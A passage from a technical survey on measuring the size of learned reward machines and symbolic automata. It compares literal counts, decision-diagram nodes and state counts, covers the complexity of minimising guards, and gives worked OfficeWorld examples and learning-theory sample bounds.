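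No such formula has fewer than 64 literals. The proof uses a theorem of Khrapchenko, stated in *The quantum adversary method and classical formula size lower bounds*. Let A be the set of valuations that make a guard false, B the set that make it true, and C the set of pairs, one from each, that differ in exactly one proposition. Any formula for the guard has at least |C|² / (|A| × |B|) literals. For parity, A and B have 128 members each, and every member of A has eight neighbours in B, so C has 1,024 members. The bound is therefore 1,024² / 128² = 64.

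The saving depends on deep nesting. DNF has two layers, an "or" of "and"s, and for large k even three or four are too few. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that formulas for parity with any fixed number of layers d grow exponentially in k^(1/(d−1)). This theorem describes growth and gives little information about small machines. *Separating Circuits* states a version for circuits with explicit constants, and for two layers and eight propositions its lower bound on size is only about 2.

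If guards may also use "exclusive or", parity needs each proposition only once, so the literal count is 8. *The complexity of formula minimization* (Buchfuhrer, 2008) gives parity as the simplest case where this operator helps. A literal count therefore means little unless we know which operators the guards may use.

A decision diagram needs 15 inner nodes. It tests the first proposition at one node and each later one at two, one for "odd so far" and one for "even so far", so the count is 1 + 2 × 7. Bryant gives the general count as 2k + 1 nodes in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, including the two endpoints for true and false.

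### Decision diagrams and the order of the tests

Unlike formulas, decision diagrams have a canonical form. We can shrink any diagram by deleting tests whose two branches lead to the same node and by merging identical parts. Bryant proved that, for a fixed order of propositions, this always produces the same diagram, and that every other diagram for the same function has more nodes. The same steps work when the diagram's leaves are successor states, so the whole machine has a unique smallest form once we fix the order and minimise the states. Fisman and colleagues remark that two distinct BDDs can represent the same formula, but this happens only if they use different orders or at least one is not fully reduced.

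The canonical diagram never tests a proposition that makes no difference, so adding an irrelevant proposition doesn't change its size. Negation doesn't change its size either, because it only swaps true and false at the end. In DNF, by contrast, negating "both items of some pair" turned 4 conjunctions into 16.

The difficulty is choosing the order. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, uses this same guard as an example:

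(a1 ∧ b1) ∨ (a2 ∧ b2) ∨ … ∨ (an ∧ bn)

If each a comes immediately before its partner b, the diagram needs only one inner node per proposition, or 2n in total, because the only thing that matters after each pair is whether a complete pair has been found.

If all the a's come first, the diagram must record which of them were true, so its first n levels form a full binary tree with 2^n − 1 nodes. Testing the b's takes another 2^n − 1, for a total of 2^(n+1) − 2. For ten pairs, the diagram has 20 inner nodes in the good order and 2,046 in the bad one.

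The table compares the four-pair version of this guard with parity, both over eight propositions. The edge counts allow parallel edges to overlap.

| Measure | Odd number true | Some pair complete |
|---|---|---|
| Table entries for one state | 256 | 256 |
| Edges in neat form | 128 | 4 |
| Literals in DNF | 1,024 | 8 |
| Literals with "and", "or" and "not" | 64 | 8 |
| Diagram nodes, partners adjacent | 15 | 8 |
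| Diagram nodes, all a's first | 15 | 30 |

The guards rank in opposite orders of size in the last two rows. If both guards fitted its traces, a learner that minimises diagram nodes would choose the pair condition under one variable order and parity under the other.

A good order doesn't always exist. Bryant showed that the middle digits of a product of two binary numbers need exponentially large diagrams in every order. But if a condition depends only on how many propositions are true, such as parity or "at least four of eight", its diagram grows at most with the square of the number of propositions in any order. "At least four of eight" takes 20 inner nodes, compared with 70 conjunctions and 280 literals in DNF.

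### How hard it is to find the smallest guard

The difficulty depends on what a program is given. Finding the DNF with the fewest conjunctions is NP-complete when the program is given the full truth table for a guard. William Masek proved this in the 1970s but never published it, and Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues give a simple proof in *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*. The result is strong because the table already has 2^k entries and the program may take time polynomial in that number.

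They also discuss a greedy method that repeatedly adds the conjunction covering the most uncovered valuations. The resulting DNF has at most O(k) times as many conjunctions as necessary, and they construct a case where this factor is proportional to k.

A learner usually has only part of the table, since its traces contain only some of the labels, and the guard may take either value on the rest. Allender and colleagues note that finding the smallest DNF is still NP-hard when the table has undefined entries. If the input lists only the valuations with known answers, even finding a DNF within a factor of k^ε of the smallest size is NP-hard for some constant ε > 0.

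If the program starts from a formula, as it does when it simplifies an existing symbolic automaton, finding the smallest equivalent guard is at least as hard as testing satisfiability. *Minimization for Generalized Boolean Formulas* (2011) explains that an unsatisfiable guard always shrinks to a formula of some small constant size, so a program that could find the smallest version of any guard could also determine whether the guard can ever be true. Restricting the operators can make the problem easier. With "and" alone, for example, we only have to delete repeated literals and check for contradictions.

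For unrestricted formulas, the problem is probably harder than any in NP. *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization* (2008) proves that it is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ. Problems in this class ask whether something exists that passes a test in every case, here a short formula that agrees with the original on all valuations. Buchfuhrer notes that even a program with instant answers to all NP questions could not solve this problem in polynomial time, unless a widely believed conjecture about complexity classes is false. He credits Christopher Umans with proving Σ₂ᵖ-completeness for DNF in 1998.

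Buchfuhrer's proof reduces a covering problem to finding a shortest equivalent formula. Let D be a DNF and consider D ∨ (z ∧ (¬x1 ∨ … ∨ ¬xn)), where z is a new proposition. When z is false, the formula is equivalent to D, so any shorter version must still express D. When z is true, the formula needs only enough of the literals ¬x1 to ¬xn to cover the valuations that D misses. After some adjustments to rule out other ways of shortening the formula, the length of the shortest version determines the smallest number of literals needed, and finding that number is a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem.

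Finding even a near-minimal answer can be hard. *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σ₂ᵖ minimization problems* (Dick and Umans, 2009) shows that several variants of DNF minimisation remain Σ₂ᵖ-hard even if the answer may be up to n^(1/3−ε) times the minimum, or n^(1/2−ε) times for some variants, on inputs of size n.

Finding the smallest decision diagram is easy when the variable order is fixed, but choosing the best order is hard. *Improving the variable ordering of OBDDs is NP-complete* (Bollig and Wegener, 1996) shows that it is NP-complete to decide, given a diagram and a number s, whether some order gives an equivalent diagram with at most s nodes. The problem is in NP because a proposed order can be checked by building the smaller diagram. For formulas, even checking that a short candidate is equivalent to the original is difficult.

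In a symbolic automaton, many guards may share one diagram. *The Complexity of the Optimal Variable Ordering Problems* (Tani, Hamaguchi and Yajima, 1996) proves that finding the best variable order for such a shared diagram is also NP-complete. Sieling's *On the Existence of Polynomial Time Approximation Schemes for OBDD Minimization* shows that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best size. His *The Nonapproximability of OBDD Minimization* (1998) strengthens this result by showing that no such algorithm can guarantee a size within even a constant factor of the best.

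These theorems describe what happens as the number of propositions grows, but OfficeWorld has only eight. Eight propositions give 3^8 = 6,561 conjunctions and 40,320 orders of the propositions, so a program can list them all. Twenty give about 3.5 billion conjunctions and 2.4 × 10^18 orders. A learner also has to choose guards for many edges at once, as well as the states those edges connect, so its search can become impractical while minimizing a single guard is still practical.

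### Largest guard or total guard size

The triple ⟨n, m, l⟩ records only the largest guard, which makes it useful for worst-case bounds. For example, the largest guard in a product is at most about l1 + l2, regardless of the other guards. But n × m × l can greatly overestimate the size of the whole machine. For the Coffee machine, it is 36, while the sizes of the five guards add up to 13.

The size of the largest guard is a poor objective for a learner. Suppose a machine has ten edges and one of them needs 8 literals. The other nine can have 1 literal each or 8 each without changing the maximum, although the total goes from 17 to 80. A learner that minimises the maximum is not rewarded for simplifying those nine guards. It can also lower the maximum by splitting edges. The four-pair condition has a largest guard of 8 literals when written as one edge and 2 when written as four, although the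 total is 8 in both cases.

Total literal count is therefore a better measure of how much a person has to read, or how much memory a list of guards takes. Splitting a DNF guard into edges or merging the edges again does not change the count, but it still depends on the allowed operators, the overlap rule and whether self-loops are written out.

Edge count is more sensitive to form. In a normalized machine with the fewest states, it is the number of ordered pairs of states with at least one label leading from the first to the second. The task fixes this number, but a one-literal guard adds as much to it as a guard for the parity of eight propositions. In a neat machine, edge count reflects the complexity of the conditions, although an edge with one literal counts as much as an edge with eight.

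Decision diagrams can also be measured by a maximum or a total. *On the Minimization of (Complete) Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (2014) distinguishes a diagram's size from its width, a measure of its largest level, and notes that both depend heavily on the order of the propositions. The total number of nodes determines how much memory a diagram needs, but it has little bearing on the time needed to run the machine, because a diagram tests each proposition at most once per step. With eight propositions, the machine finds its next state after at most eight tests, even if the diagram has thousands of nodes.

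## Worked comparisons in which the counts disagree

Which of two guards is smaller can depend on the measure. This matters to a learner only if it also happens between machines that fit the same traces, and the two examples below show that it can. In the first, the machine with the fewest states has twice as many literals as an alternative. In the second, two machines tie on states and edges, and the order of tests in a decision diagram determines which is smaller. Both examples are constructed, so they don't show how often the counts disagree on traces from real tasks.

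### Seven traces and two machines

Suppose the coffee task has no decorations but has two propositions that are irrelevant to it: x (the light is on) and y (the radio is on). With c and o, that makes four propositions and 16 labels. The agent has recorded seven traces:

| Trace | Outcome |
|---|---|
| {c}, {o, x} | goal |
| {c}, {o, y} | goal |
| {o} | incomplete |
| {o, x, y} | incomplete |
| {c} | incomplete |
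| {c}, {} | incomplete |
| {}, {o, x, y} | incomplete |

Machine A has a start state and an accepting state, and it accepts as soon as exactly one of the light and the radio is on. Machine B waits for coffee and then for the office. Both stay in their current state when no guard holds.

B expresses the task the designer intended, but A also fits all seven traces. In both successful episodes, either the light or the radio happened to be on at the office, but not both. At all other steps, they were both on or both off.

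| Measure | Machine A | Machine B | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 2 | 3 | A |
| Table entries, without the accept row | 16 | 32 | A |
| Edges, at most one per pair of states | 1 | 2 | A |
| Edges, conjunctions only | 2 | 2 | tie |
| Literals | 4 | 2 | B |
| Decision diagram nodes | 3 | 2 | B |

A's guards are x ∧ ¬y and ¬x ∧ y, either on separate edges or joined by "or" on a single edge. Its diagram tests x at one node and then y at one of two nodes. B's guards are c and o, and each has a diagram with one node.

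For a fixed set of k propositions, a table's size is the number of states times 2^k, so ranking machines by table size is the same as ranking them by states. A row has 16 entries whether it sends every label to the same place or separates the labels by a complicated rule about lights and radios. A state's transitions can therefore depend on irrelevant propositions without enlarging the table, while recording that the agent has coffee requires a new row. The reverse is true when we count literals or diagram nodes. B's extra state adds nothing in itself, but every mention of x and y adds to A's size.

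The last two traces are needed to exclude a trivial machine. The other incomplete traces have one label each and the goal traces have two, so a machine that accepts after any two labels would fit them all. This machine has three states, two edges and no literals, because Furelos-Blanco and colleagues allow unconditional edges. Parac and colleagues delete empty labels from traces before learning. Doing so here would turn the last two traces into {c} and {o, x, y}, and the trivial machine would fit again.

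With all seven traces, no machine has fewer literals than B. After {c}, the machine must accept {o, x} and {o, y} but not {}, and o is the only single literal that separates those two from {}. At the office, the machine must accept after {c} but not at the start or after {}, and this distinction takes at least one more literal.

A has the fewest literals of any two-state machine. A two-state machine is still in its start state after {c}, so the same guard must hold for {o, x} and {o, y} and fail for {o} and {o, x, y}. When o is true and c is false, this guard reduces to "exactly one of x and y", which takes four literals.

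A learner that minimises states and uses literals only to break ties therefore returns A, and one that minimises literals returns B. A learner could also minimise a weighted sum of the two counts. If each state counts as w literals, the total is 2w + 4 for A and 3w + 2 for B, so the learner returns A when w is more than 2. Description lengths in bits are one way to set w.

To speed up the search in their OfficeWorld experiments, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues allow only one conjunctive edge from any state to any other. A needs two such edges, so this limit also settles the comparison by excluding every two-state machine and raising the minimum number of states to three.

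### How far apart the counts can get

The gap in literals can be as large as we like while the gap in states stays at one. Suppose eight irrelevant propositions replace the light and the radio, with an odd number of them true at the end of every goal trace and an even number true at every other step. If the traces include every combination of the eight at the office, the two-state machine has to test for parity.

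| Measure | Parity machine | Coffee, then office |
|---|---|---|
| States | 2 | 3 |
| Table entries, without the accept row | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Edges, conjunctions only | 128 | 2 |
| Literals in DNF | 1,024 | 2 |
| Diagram nodes | 15 | 2 |

A learner that minimises states still returns the parity machine, whether it writes tables or guards.

Such coincidences can be less neat than parity. If a task has no dead ends, a two-state machine fits the data whenever each goal trace ends in a label that appears nowhere else in the traces. The machine accepts on those labels and stays in its initial state on all others. This happens more easily as the number of irrelevant propositions grows, because labels then rarely repeat.

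Suppose that 20 irrelevant propositions switch on and off at random at every step. The agent has recorded 50 goal traces, and its data contain 5,000 labels besides the 50 final ones. Two labels agree on all 20 propositions with probability 1 in 1,048,576. Pairing each final label with each of the others gives 250,000 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair matches is at most 24%. A two-state machine therefore fits everything the agent has seen with probability at least 76%, however many stages the task has. Most propositions in published tasks are much less random, since they describe objects that stay in one place.

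More data can also remove the disagreement. Suppose the agent delivers coffee once with the light and the radio both off, which adds the goal trace {c}, {o} to the original seven. No two-state machine then fits the data, because it would be in its start state after {c}, and from there the label {o} must not lead to acceptance. B now has the fewest states and the fewest literals.

### Two versions of the Coffee machine

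Counts can also disagree for reasons other than irrelevant propositions. Parac and colleagues use a Coffee machine in which stepping on a decoration always means failure. We call this machine strict. We call the one from Furelos-Blanco and colleagues lenient, because it ignores the decoration if the agent picks up or delivers coffee on the same step.

| From | To | Lenient guard | Strict guard |
|---|---|---|---|
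| u0 | u1 | c ∧ ¬o | c ∧ ¬o ∧ ¬∗ |
| u0 | accept | c ∧ o | c ∧ o ∧ ¬∗ |
| u0 | reject | ∗ ∧ ¬c | ∗ |
| u1 | accept | o | o ∧ ¬∗ |
| u1 | reject | ∗ ∧ ¬o | ∗ |

Both machines have 4 states and 5 edges, and with eight propositions each needs 512 table entries for its two working states. The lenient machine has 9 literals and the strict one has 10. Each guard is the only single conjunction that matches exactly the labels it covers, so removing a literal from either machine would change its behaviour.

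The strict and lenient machines disagree on 128 of the 512 table entries, or a quarter. At u0, the 64 labels that contain both c and ∗ lead to reject in the strict machine. In the lenient machine, half of them lead to u1 and half to accept. At u1, the 64 labels that contain both o and ∗ lead to reject in the strict machine and to accept in the lenient one.

A learner that minimises literals would choose the lenient machine over the strict one, although a designer who included decorations probably wanted the agent to avoid them. Counting literals led to the intended machine in the example with the light and the radio, but here it probably does not.

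The one-literal difference comes entirely from u0, where the lenient guards have 6 literals and the strict guards have 7. At u1 both versions have 3. Combining the lenient guards at u0 with the strict guards at u1 therefore gives a third machine, also with 9 literals. This machine ignores a breakage when the agent picks up coffee, but not when the agent delivers it. For a learner that minimises literals, the count does not favour either this machine or the lenient one.

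The difference at u0 comes from keeping the machine deterministic. When coffee and a decoration occur together, one event has to take priority, and every guard for the other event needs an extra negation. Coffee has two guards at u0 and breakage has one, so giving priority to coffee adds ¬c to one guard, while giving priority to breakage adds ¬∗ to two.

If the machine instead tried its edges in a fixed order and took the first whose guard held, it would not need these negations. The lenient machine would try c ∧ o, then c, then ∗ at u0, and o, then ∗ at u1. The strict machine would have the same guards but try ∗ first in both states. Both would have 6 literals, so a learner that minimises literals would no longer choose one over the other.

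### Six orders, three rankings

Either machine can have the smaller decision diagram, depending on how the propositions are ordered. The table below gives the node counts for each order of the three relevant propositions. Each machine has one multi-terminal diagram, in which u0 and u1 share any identical parts. The other five propositions add no nodes.

| Order of tests | Lenient | Strict | Smaller |
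|---|---|---|---|
| c, o, ∗ | 5 | 5 | tie |
| c, ∗, o | 5 | 4 | strict |
| o, c, ∗ | 6 | 7 | lenient |
| o, ∗, c | 9 | 8 | strict |
| ∗, c, o | 6 | 4 | strict |
| ∗, o, c | 10 | 6 | strict |

The strict machine gains most when the diagram tests ∗ first, because a true result leads straight to reject. In the order ∗, c, o, each state needs a node for ∗, u0 needs another for c, and both states share one for o, for a total of four nodes. The lenient machine can't stop at ∗, because it must still test whether the agent has picked up or delivered coffee on the same step.

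When ∗ comes last, the strict machine must test it at the end of every branch. In the order o, c, ∗, the strict machine needs three nodes for ∗, one for each of the successors u0, u1 and accept, while the lenient machine needs two.

The node count depends on sharing as well as order. In the order c, o, ∗, the strict machine's whole diagram for u1 already appears inside its diagram for u0, so u1 adds no nodes. If each state had its own diagram, the totals would be 5 for the lenient machine and 8 for the strict one instead of a tie. If a learner can choose the best order for each machine, the strict machine is smaller, with 4 nodes to the lenient machine's 5.

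### What the traces leave open

A learner that counts only states can't choose between machines that differ only in table entries no trace uses. With n states and u unused entries, there are n^u ways to complete the table.

The encodings that learners give to satisfiability solvers show this freedom. *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto, 2016) describes one by Heule and Verwer. For every letter and pair of states, a variable is true if the letter leads from the first state to the second. Clauses require exactly one successor for each state and letter, and make the transitions that the traces use agree with those traces. If no trace uses a given state and letter together, the solver can choose any of the n states as the successor.

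The program tries increasing numbers of states until one allows a solution, then returns whichever solution the solver found. *DFAMiner* (2024) similarly uses a solver to check whether any complete DFA with n states separates the positive examples from the negative ones.

Ulyantsev and colleagues add constraints that fix the numbering of the states, which removes copies of a machine that differ only in the names of their states. The constraints don't remove any of the n^u completions, because those are different machines.

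If n is the fewest states that fit the traces, no two completions behave the same on every label sequence. Each completion is already minimal, since merging equivalent states would give a smaller machine that still fits. Two minimal machines with the same behaviour must match state for state. The traces must reach every state, or we could delete the states they miss. The traces therefore determine which state matches which, so two completions that differ in any entry cannot match.

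The seven traces from the first example use only 6 of the two-state machine's 16 labels. The other 10 can each lead to either state, which gives 1,024 two-state machines with different behaviour. A, which has the fewest literals of these, accepts on 8 labels, including {x}, so an agent could earn the reward by turning on the light. If the 10 unused labels all led back to the start state, the machine would accept on only two labels, {o, x} and {o, y}.

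The problem remains after the eighth trace rules out two-state machines. Machine B then uses 4 entries in each of its two working rows, and each of the other 24 entries can lead to any of three states. B is therefore one of 3^24, or about 282 billion, remaining three-state machines with different behaviour.

Using the guard c in machine B means guessing the transitions for entries the agent has never used. The guard covers {c, x}, so picking up coffee with the light on counts as picking up coffee. Every trace had the light off at the coffee machine, so a table that stays in the same state on every unused entry would not count this pickup. Minimising guards favours short guards that also cover similar labels. Designers often want this generalisation, but it comes from the choice of measure rather than from the traces.

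The encoding Ulyantsev and colleagues describe includes only letters that appear in the examples, so {c, x} would have no column and someone would have to add a rule for it.

*Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (2013) mentions one possible rule, which starts from a tree containing all the recorded examples and sends every missing transition to a rejecting state with no exit. The resulting automaton accepts only the positive examples. In the light-and-radio example, an agent that took one extra step on the way to the coffee machine would get no reward.

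### The effect of staying put by default

Symbolic machines often use a default when no listed transition applies. Under the convention of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, the machine stays in its current state. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) draws the self-loops but labels them "otherwise". In both cases, staying in a state adds no literals to the count, while leaving it requires at least one edge.

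The same default gives different results in a transition table and in a machine with short guards. Suppose no training trace contains a decoration together with coffee or the office. The table below shows what happens on some of these unseen labels, including the results for a transition table in which every unseen entry keeps the machine in its current state.

| State and label | Lenient guards | Strict guards | Table that stays put |
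|---|---|---|---|
| u0, {c, ∗} | u1 | reject | u0 |
| u0, {c, o, ∗} | accept | reject | u0 |
| u1, {o, ∗} | accept | reject | u1 |

All three machines have the same number of states and agree on every training trace. In the table, the default covers every label that training did not include, whereas with guards it covers only labels for which no guard holds. Shorter guards therefore leave fewer labels to the default.

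Defaults also change the counts. If we write out all self-loops, A goes from 4 literals to 8 and B from 2 to 4, so B still has half as many. The strict Coffee machine then has 14 literals and the lenient one has 13. If a missing edge means failure instead, they have 12 and 9, so the difference grows from 1 to 3.

None of these changes reverses the ranking, but a default can reverse it when the condition for waiting is complicated to describe. Suppose one machine moves on when the agent has both items from either of two pairs, (a1 ∧ b1) ∨ (a2 ∧ b2), and another moves on only when the agent has all four items and a key, a1 ∧ b1 ∧ a2 ∧ b2 ∧ key. Both fit a goal trace in which all five propositions become true at once.

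If the self-loops for waiting are not counted, the first machine is smaller, with 4 literals to the second's 5. Counting them as conjunctive edges reverses the order. The first machine waits when at least one item is missing from each pair, which takes four edges with two literals each and brings its total to 12. The second waits when any of its five propositions is false, which takes five edges with one literal each and brings its total to 10.

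### Does it matter what happens on unseen labels?

These choices are harmless in a fixed environment with accurate labels. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues never place a decoration in the same cell as anything else. Coffee and mail can share a cell with each other, and with the office or one of A, B, C and D. This allows 25 labels, of which 24 have no decoration and the other is {∗}. None of the 128 disputed entries can arise, so the lenient and strict machines give the same rewards in every episode.

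Problems start when the environment changes, for example when somebody puts a vase in front of the nearer of the grid's two coffee machines. An agent trained with the lenient automaton can walk through the vase, take the coffee and still expect its reward at the office. With the strict automaton, the agent has to use the other coffee machine. If the transition table instead leaves the state unchanged, the agent also has to use the other coffee machine, but the automaton does not record breaking the vase as a failure.

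Further learning can repair some of this. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' algorithm learns a new automaton whenever an episode contradicts the current one. If breaking the vase ends the episode, the dead-end trace {c, ∗} rules out the lenient machine, but it doesn't determine what should happen on {o, ∗} or {c, o, ∗}. Four machines, including the strict one, now tie for the smallest at 10 literals. If learning stops before somebody moves the vase, even the first error remains.

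Training in several environments helps if they include the cases the learner needs to tell apart. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues show a grid in which the agent can't reach the office without passing a coffee machine. An automaton learned from this grid alone requires only reaching the office. Partly for this reason, their OfficeWorld experiments use sets of 50 randomly generated grids. But all the grids follow the same placement rules, which never put coffee and a decoration in the same cell.

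Noisy sensors can make unseen labels matter even if every object stays in place. In an example by Parac and colleagues, each sensor is correct 99% of the time whether or not its proposition is true, and 2 of the 108 cells have a coffee machine. By Bayes' rule, when the coffee sensor fires, the probability that the cell has a coffee machine is about 65%. With six decorations, as in the grids of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, the corresponding probability for a decoration is about 85%.

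Suppose both sensors fire while the agent is certainly in u0, and treat the two probabilities as independent, as Parac and colleagues do. The two machines then assign very different probabilities to the next state:

| Next state | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| u0 | 5% | 5% |
| u1 | 65% | 10% |
| reject | 30% | 85% |

Coffee and decorations never share a cell, so at least one sensor must be wrong. The calculation nevertheless treats the two readings as independent and assigns about 56% to the impossible label {c, ∗}. The two machines handle that label differently, so an agent that relies on these probabilities may continue to the office under one machine and give up under the other. If the agent did pick up coffee and the decoration sensor was wrong, the lenient machine gives a more accurate estimate than the strict one.

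Counting guards instead of states doesn't always help with unseen labels. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues imagine adding a proposition g that is true exactly when the agent has achieved the goal. A machine with a single edge, labelled g, has two states, one literal and one diagram node. It fits every possible episode and is smaller than the Coffee machine on every measure in this section. But it leaves out coffee and the office, so it can't guide the agent towards either.

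Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suggest giving the learner negative examples, meaning traces that cannot occur. In the example with g, one would be {g}, where the agent achieves the goal without having done anything. They suggest that the agent, which would have to learn or guess which traces are impossible, could use a model of the environment to do so. For {c, ∗}, such a model could show that coffee and decorations never share a cell, but not whether the agent should be rewarded if they did, because that depends on what the designer wants.

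## Theorems on learning: how the measure changes the data and computation needed

We can measure states, edges and literals on one scale by choosing a code for writing machines down and counting the bits each machine takes. The code determines how many literals an extra state is worth. The size in bits also gives a number of traces that is enough information to pick out a nearly correct machine, but finding that machine can still take an impractical amount of computation.

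### The price of a state and of a literal

A table with n states and k propositions has n × 2^k entries. Specifying one of n successors in each entry takes log2(n) bits, so the table takes n × 2^k × log2(n) bits, or 2,048 bits for four states and eight propositions. This assumes the start state and the outcome of each state are fixed in advance.

As with table entries, minimising bits in this code is the same as minimising states. The exact number of bits a state adds matters only if the learner may also return a machine that gets some traces wrong, together with a list of corrections. Going from n to n + 1 states adds roughly 2^k × (log2(n) + 1.4) bits. With eight propositions, a fifth state adds 924 bits. Writing out the outcomes of 1,000 traces takes 1,000 bits, one each for "goal" or "not goal", so the learner would add the fifth state only if it saved more than 924 of them. With nine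 propositions, the fifth state adds 1,848 bits, and a learner with 1,000 traces would never add it. As k grows, the code comes close to a strict preference for fewer states.

We can write each guard in a symbolic machine as a list of literals followed by an end marker. There are 2k possible literals, so each symbol takes log2(2k + 1) bits. Naming the two states that an edge joins takes another 2 × log2(n) bits. At about 4.1 bits each, the Coffee machine's 9 literals and 5 end markers take 57 bits. The endpoints of its five edges take another 20, for a total of 77. If we allowed for a fifth state, the endpoints would take 23 bits.

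For the seven traces with the light and the radio, the two-state machine is smaller than the three-state machine when both are coded as tables (32 bits against 76) but larger in the guard code (23 bits against 19). In the guard code, the third state adds 2.3 bits and each literal adds 3.2, so a state counts as about 0.7 literals. This is well below the two literals per state at which the learner would switch to the two-state machine.

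If we treat a code length of L bits as a probability proportional to 2^−L, the code also determines how probable each machine is before the learner sees any data. The strict Coffee machine has one more literal than the lenient one. With eight propositions, that small difference makes the lenient machine 17 times as probable as the strict one, which is a strong preference to base on a single literal.

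### How many traces are enough

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, describes Leslie Valiant's standard for learning from random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return an answer that is wrong on less than a fraction ε of future examples. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner must have at least a 95% chance of returning a machine that gets fewer than 10% of future traces wrong.

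Let H be the set of machines that the learner may return, and suppose it returns one that fits all m of its traces. A machine that is wrong on a fraction ε or more of traces fits a random trace with probability at most 1 − ε. It fits all m with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). Even if every machine in H were this bad, the chance that at least one of them fits all the traces would be at most |H| × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

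m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

This is the Occam bound. It assumes that the traces are independent draws from a fixed distribution, that future traces come from the same distribution, and that the recorded outcomes are correct. Somebody also has to choose H before looking at the traces, and H must contain a machine that fits them.

There are 4^1024 tables with four states and eight propositions. The natural logarithm of this number is about 1,420, so about 14,000 traces are enough. There are at most 2^77 machines with four states, five edges and nine literals, so about 570 traces are enough. The table shows how these figures change with more propositions.

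| Propositions | Bits, table | Traces, table | Bits, guards | Traces, guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,048 | 14,226 | 77 | 566 |
| 20 | 8.4 million | 58 million | 95 | 689 |
| 30 | 8.6 billion | 60 billion | 103 | 745 |

The learner doesn't need to be given the task's 5 edges and 9 literals as limits in advance. It can divide δ among all machines, giving a larger share to those with shorter codes, and return the machine with the shortest code among those that fit the data. The code must then include the number of states and edges. Ten extra bits would be enough for the Coffee machine and would add about 70 traces to the bound.

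The bound gives a sufficient number of traces, but fewer may be enough. Suppose each trace is a single label, drawn at random from all 256, and a coin flip decides whether each label counts as a goal. A learner can only guess about labels it hasn't seen, and on average half its guesses are wrong. Its expected error falls to 10% after about 410 traces, far fewer than 14,000. But with 20 propositions, the same calculation gives about 1.7 million traces. If the task is an arbitrary table, no learner can avoid this exponential growth.

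### When the guard code does not help

Guards reduce the bound only if the true task has short guards. The two-state parity machine has 128 edges and 1,024 literals, so it takes about 4,960 bits in the guard code, and the bound gives 34,000 traces. Its transition table takes 512 bits, for which the bound gives about 3,600 traces.

A better guard language could shorten parity, but no language can shorten most guards. There are 2^256 different Boolean functions of eight propositions and fewer than 2^246 codes shorter than 246 bits, so fewer than one function in 1,000 can have such a code. A designer who chooses the guard code assumes that the task is one of the few with a short description, which is reasonable for tasks that people can explain in a sentence.

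The advantage of guards also shrinks if few labels ever occur. In the grid where only nine labels are possible, tables that differ only on other labels make the same errors on every trace the agent can produce, so we can count them as one. This leaves at most 4^36 tables, and about 530 traces are enough, slightly fewer than the 566 for guards. The learner doesn't need to know which nine labels can occur. If 25 labels can occur, as in the grids of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, about 1,400 traces are enough. These guarantees don't cover labels outside the training distribution, such as the one for a cell with both coffee and a decoration.

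The assumption of a fixed distribution is hard to justify in reinforcement learning. An agent that learns the machine and the task together changes its behaviour whenever it adopts a new machine, and this changes the traces it collects.

Once an agent has a machine, the machine's size also affects how much experience it needs to learn good behaviour. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, study an agent that sees the machine's current state but has to learn the transition probabilities. They bound its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with an agent that knows everything. For one version of their algorithm, the bound after T steps grows with

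√((Q²E + O²A) × T)

where Q is the number of machine states, E is the largest number of relevant labels at any of them, O is the number of environment states and A is the number of actions. A factor for how long the agent takes to get around multiplies the whole expression. The formula depends on relevant labels, not on all 2^k valuations or on the length of the guards.

In OfficeWorld, O is 108 and A is 4, so O²A is 46,656. Each cell-action pair produces one label in this model, so E is at most 432, and Q²E is at most 6,912 for a four-state machine. Most of the bound therefore comes from the grid. A standard algorithm that treats every combination of cell and machine state as unrelated has a bound proportional to QO√(AT), which is almost four times as large here if we ignore constants and logarithms.

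### Samples that identify a machine exactly

The Occam bound doesn't cover how long the learner takes to find a machine that fits. E. Mark Gold showed in 1978 that finding the smallest DFA consistent with a set of traces is NP-hard. His result is for arbitrary sets of traces, and learning can be much easier when the traces are informative.

A characteristic sample is a set of traces from which a particular learner recovers the target exactly, even after someone adds more correctly labelled traces. Fisman and colleagues call a class of automata efficiently identifiable if there is a polynomial-time learner that always returns an automaton consistent with its traces, and a polynomial-time program that builds a characteristic sample for any automaton in the class.

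DFAs are efficiently identifiable, where "efficiently" means polynomial in the number of labels, which is itself exponential in the number of propositions k. For each state, the sample uses one sequence of labels that reaches it. It joins each of these sequences, both alone and extended by every possible label, to each of a set of continuations that tell the states apart. For the Coffee machine, two continuations are enough, the empty one and {o}. With four states and 256 labels, the sample has about 2,000 traces. With 20 propositions, it has about 8.4 million.

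Short guards do not always avoid this problem, because the few labels that could show what a guard means may be hard to find. Fisman and colleagues prove that symbolic automata whose guards are arbitrary formulas over propositions are not efficiently identifiable unless P = NP. Their proof uses an automaton that accepts exactly the one-label traces that satisfy a formula φ. If φ is satisfiable, the characteristic sample must include a label that satisfies it, because otherwise the learner could not tell φ from the guard "false". If φ is unsatisfiable, no such label exists, so a program that built these samples in polynomial time would also solve the satisfiability problem in polynomial time.

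The hard step in this proof is building the sample, which is the teacher's job. The proof doesn't show that a learner needs many traces, or much time once it has good ones. Fisman and colleagues sometimes describe the result more broadly, as ruling out learning with polynomial time and data. But their definition of that weaker property requires only that a small sample exists, and the proof relies on a program that constructs one.

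The obstacle remains when guards are written in DNF. A label that satisfies a DNF guard is easy to find, but the sample also needs a label that fails it, if there is one, and deciding whether there is one is as hard as satisfiability. Neither problem matters in practice with only eight propositions.

### Why intervals need so few examples

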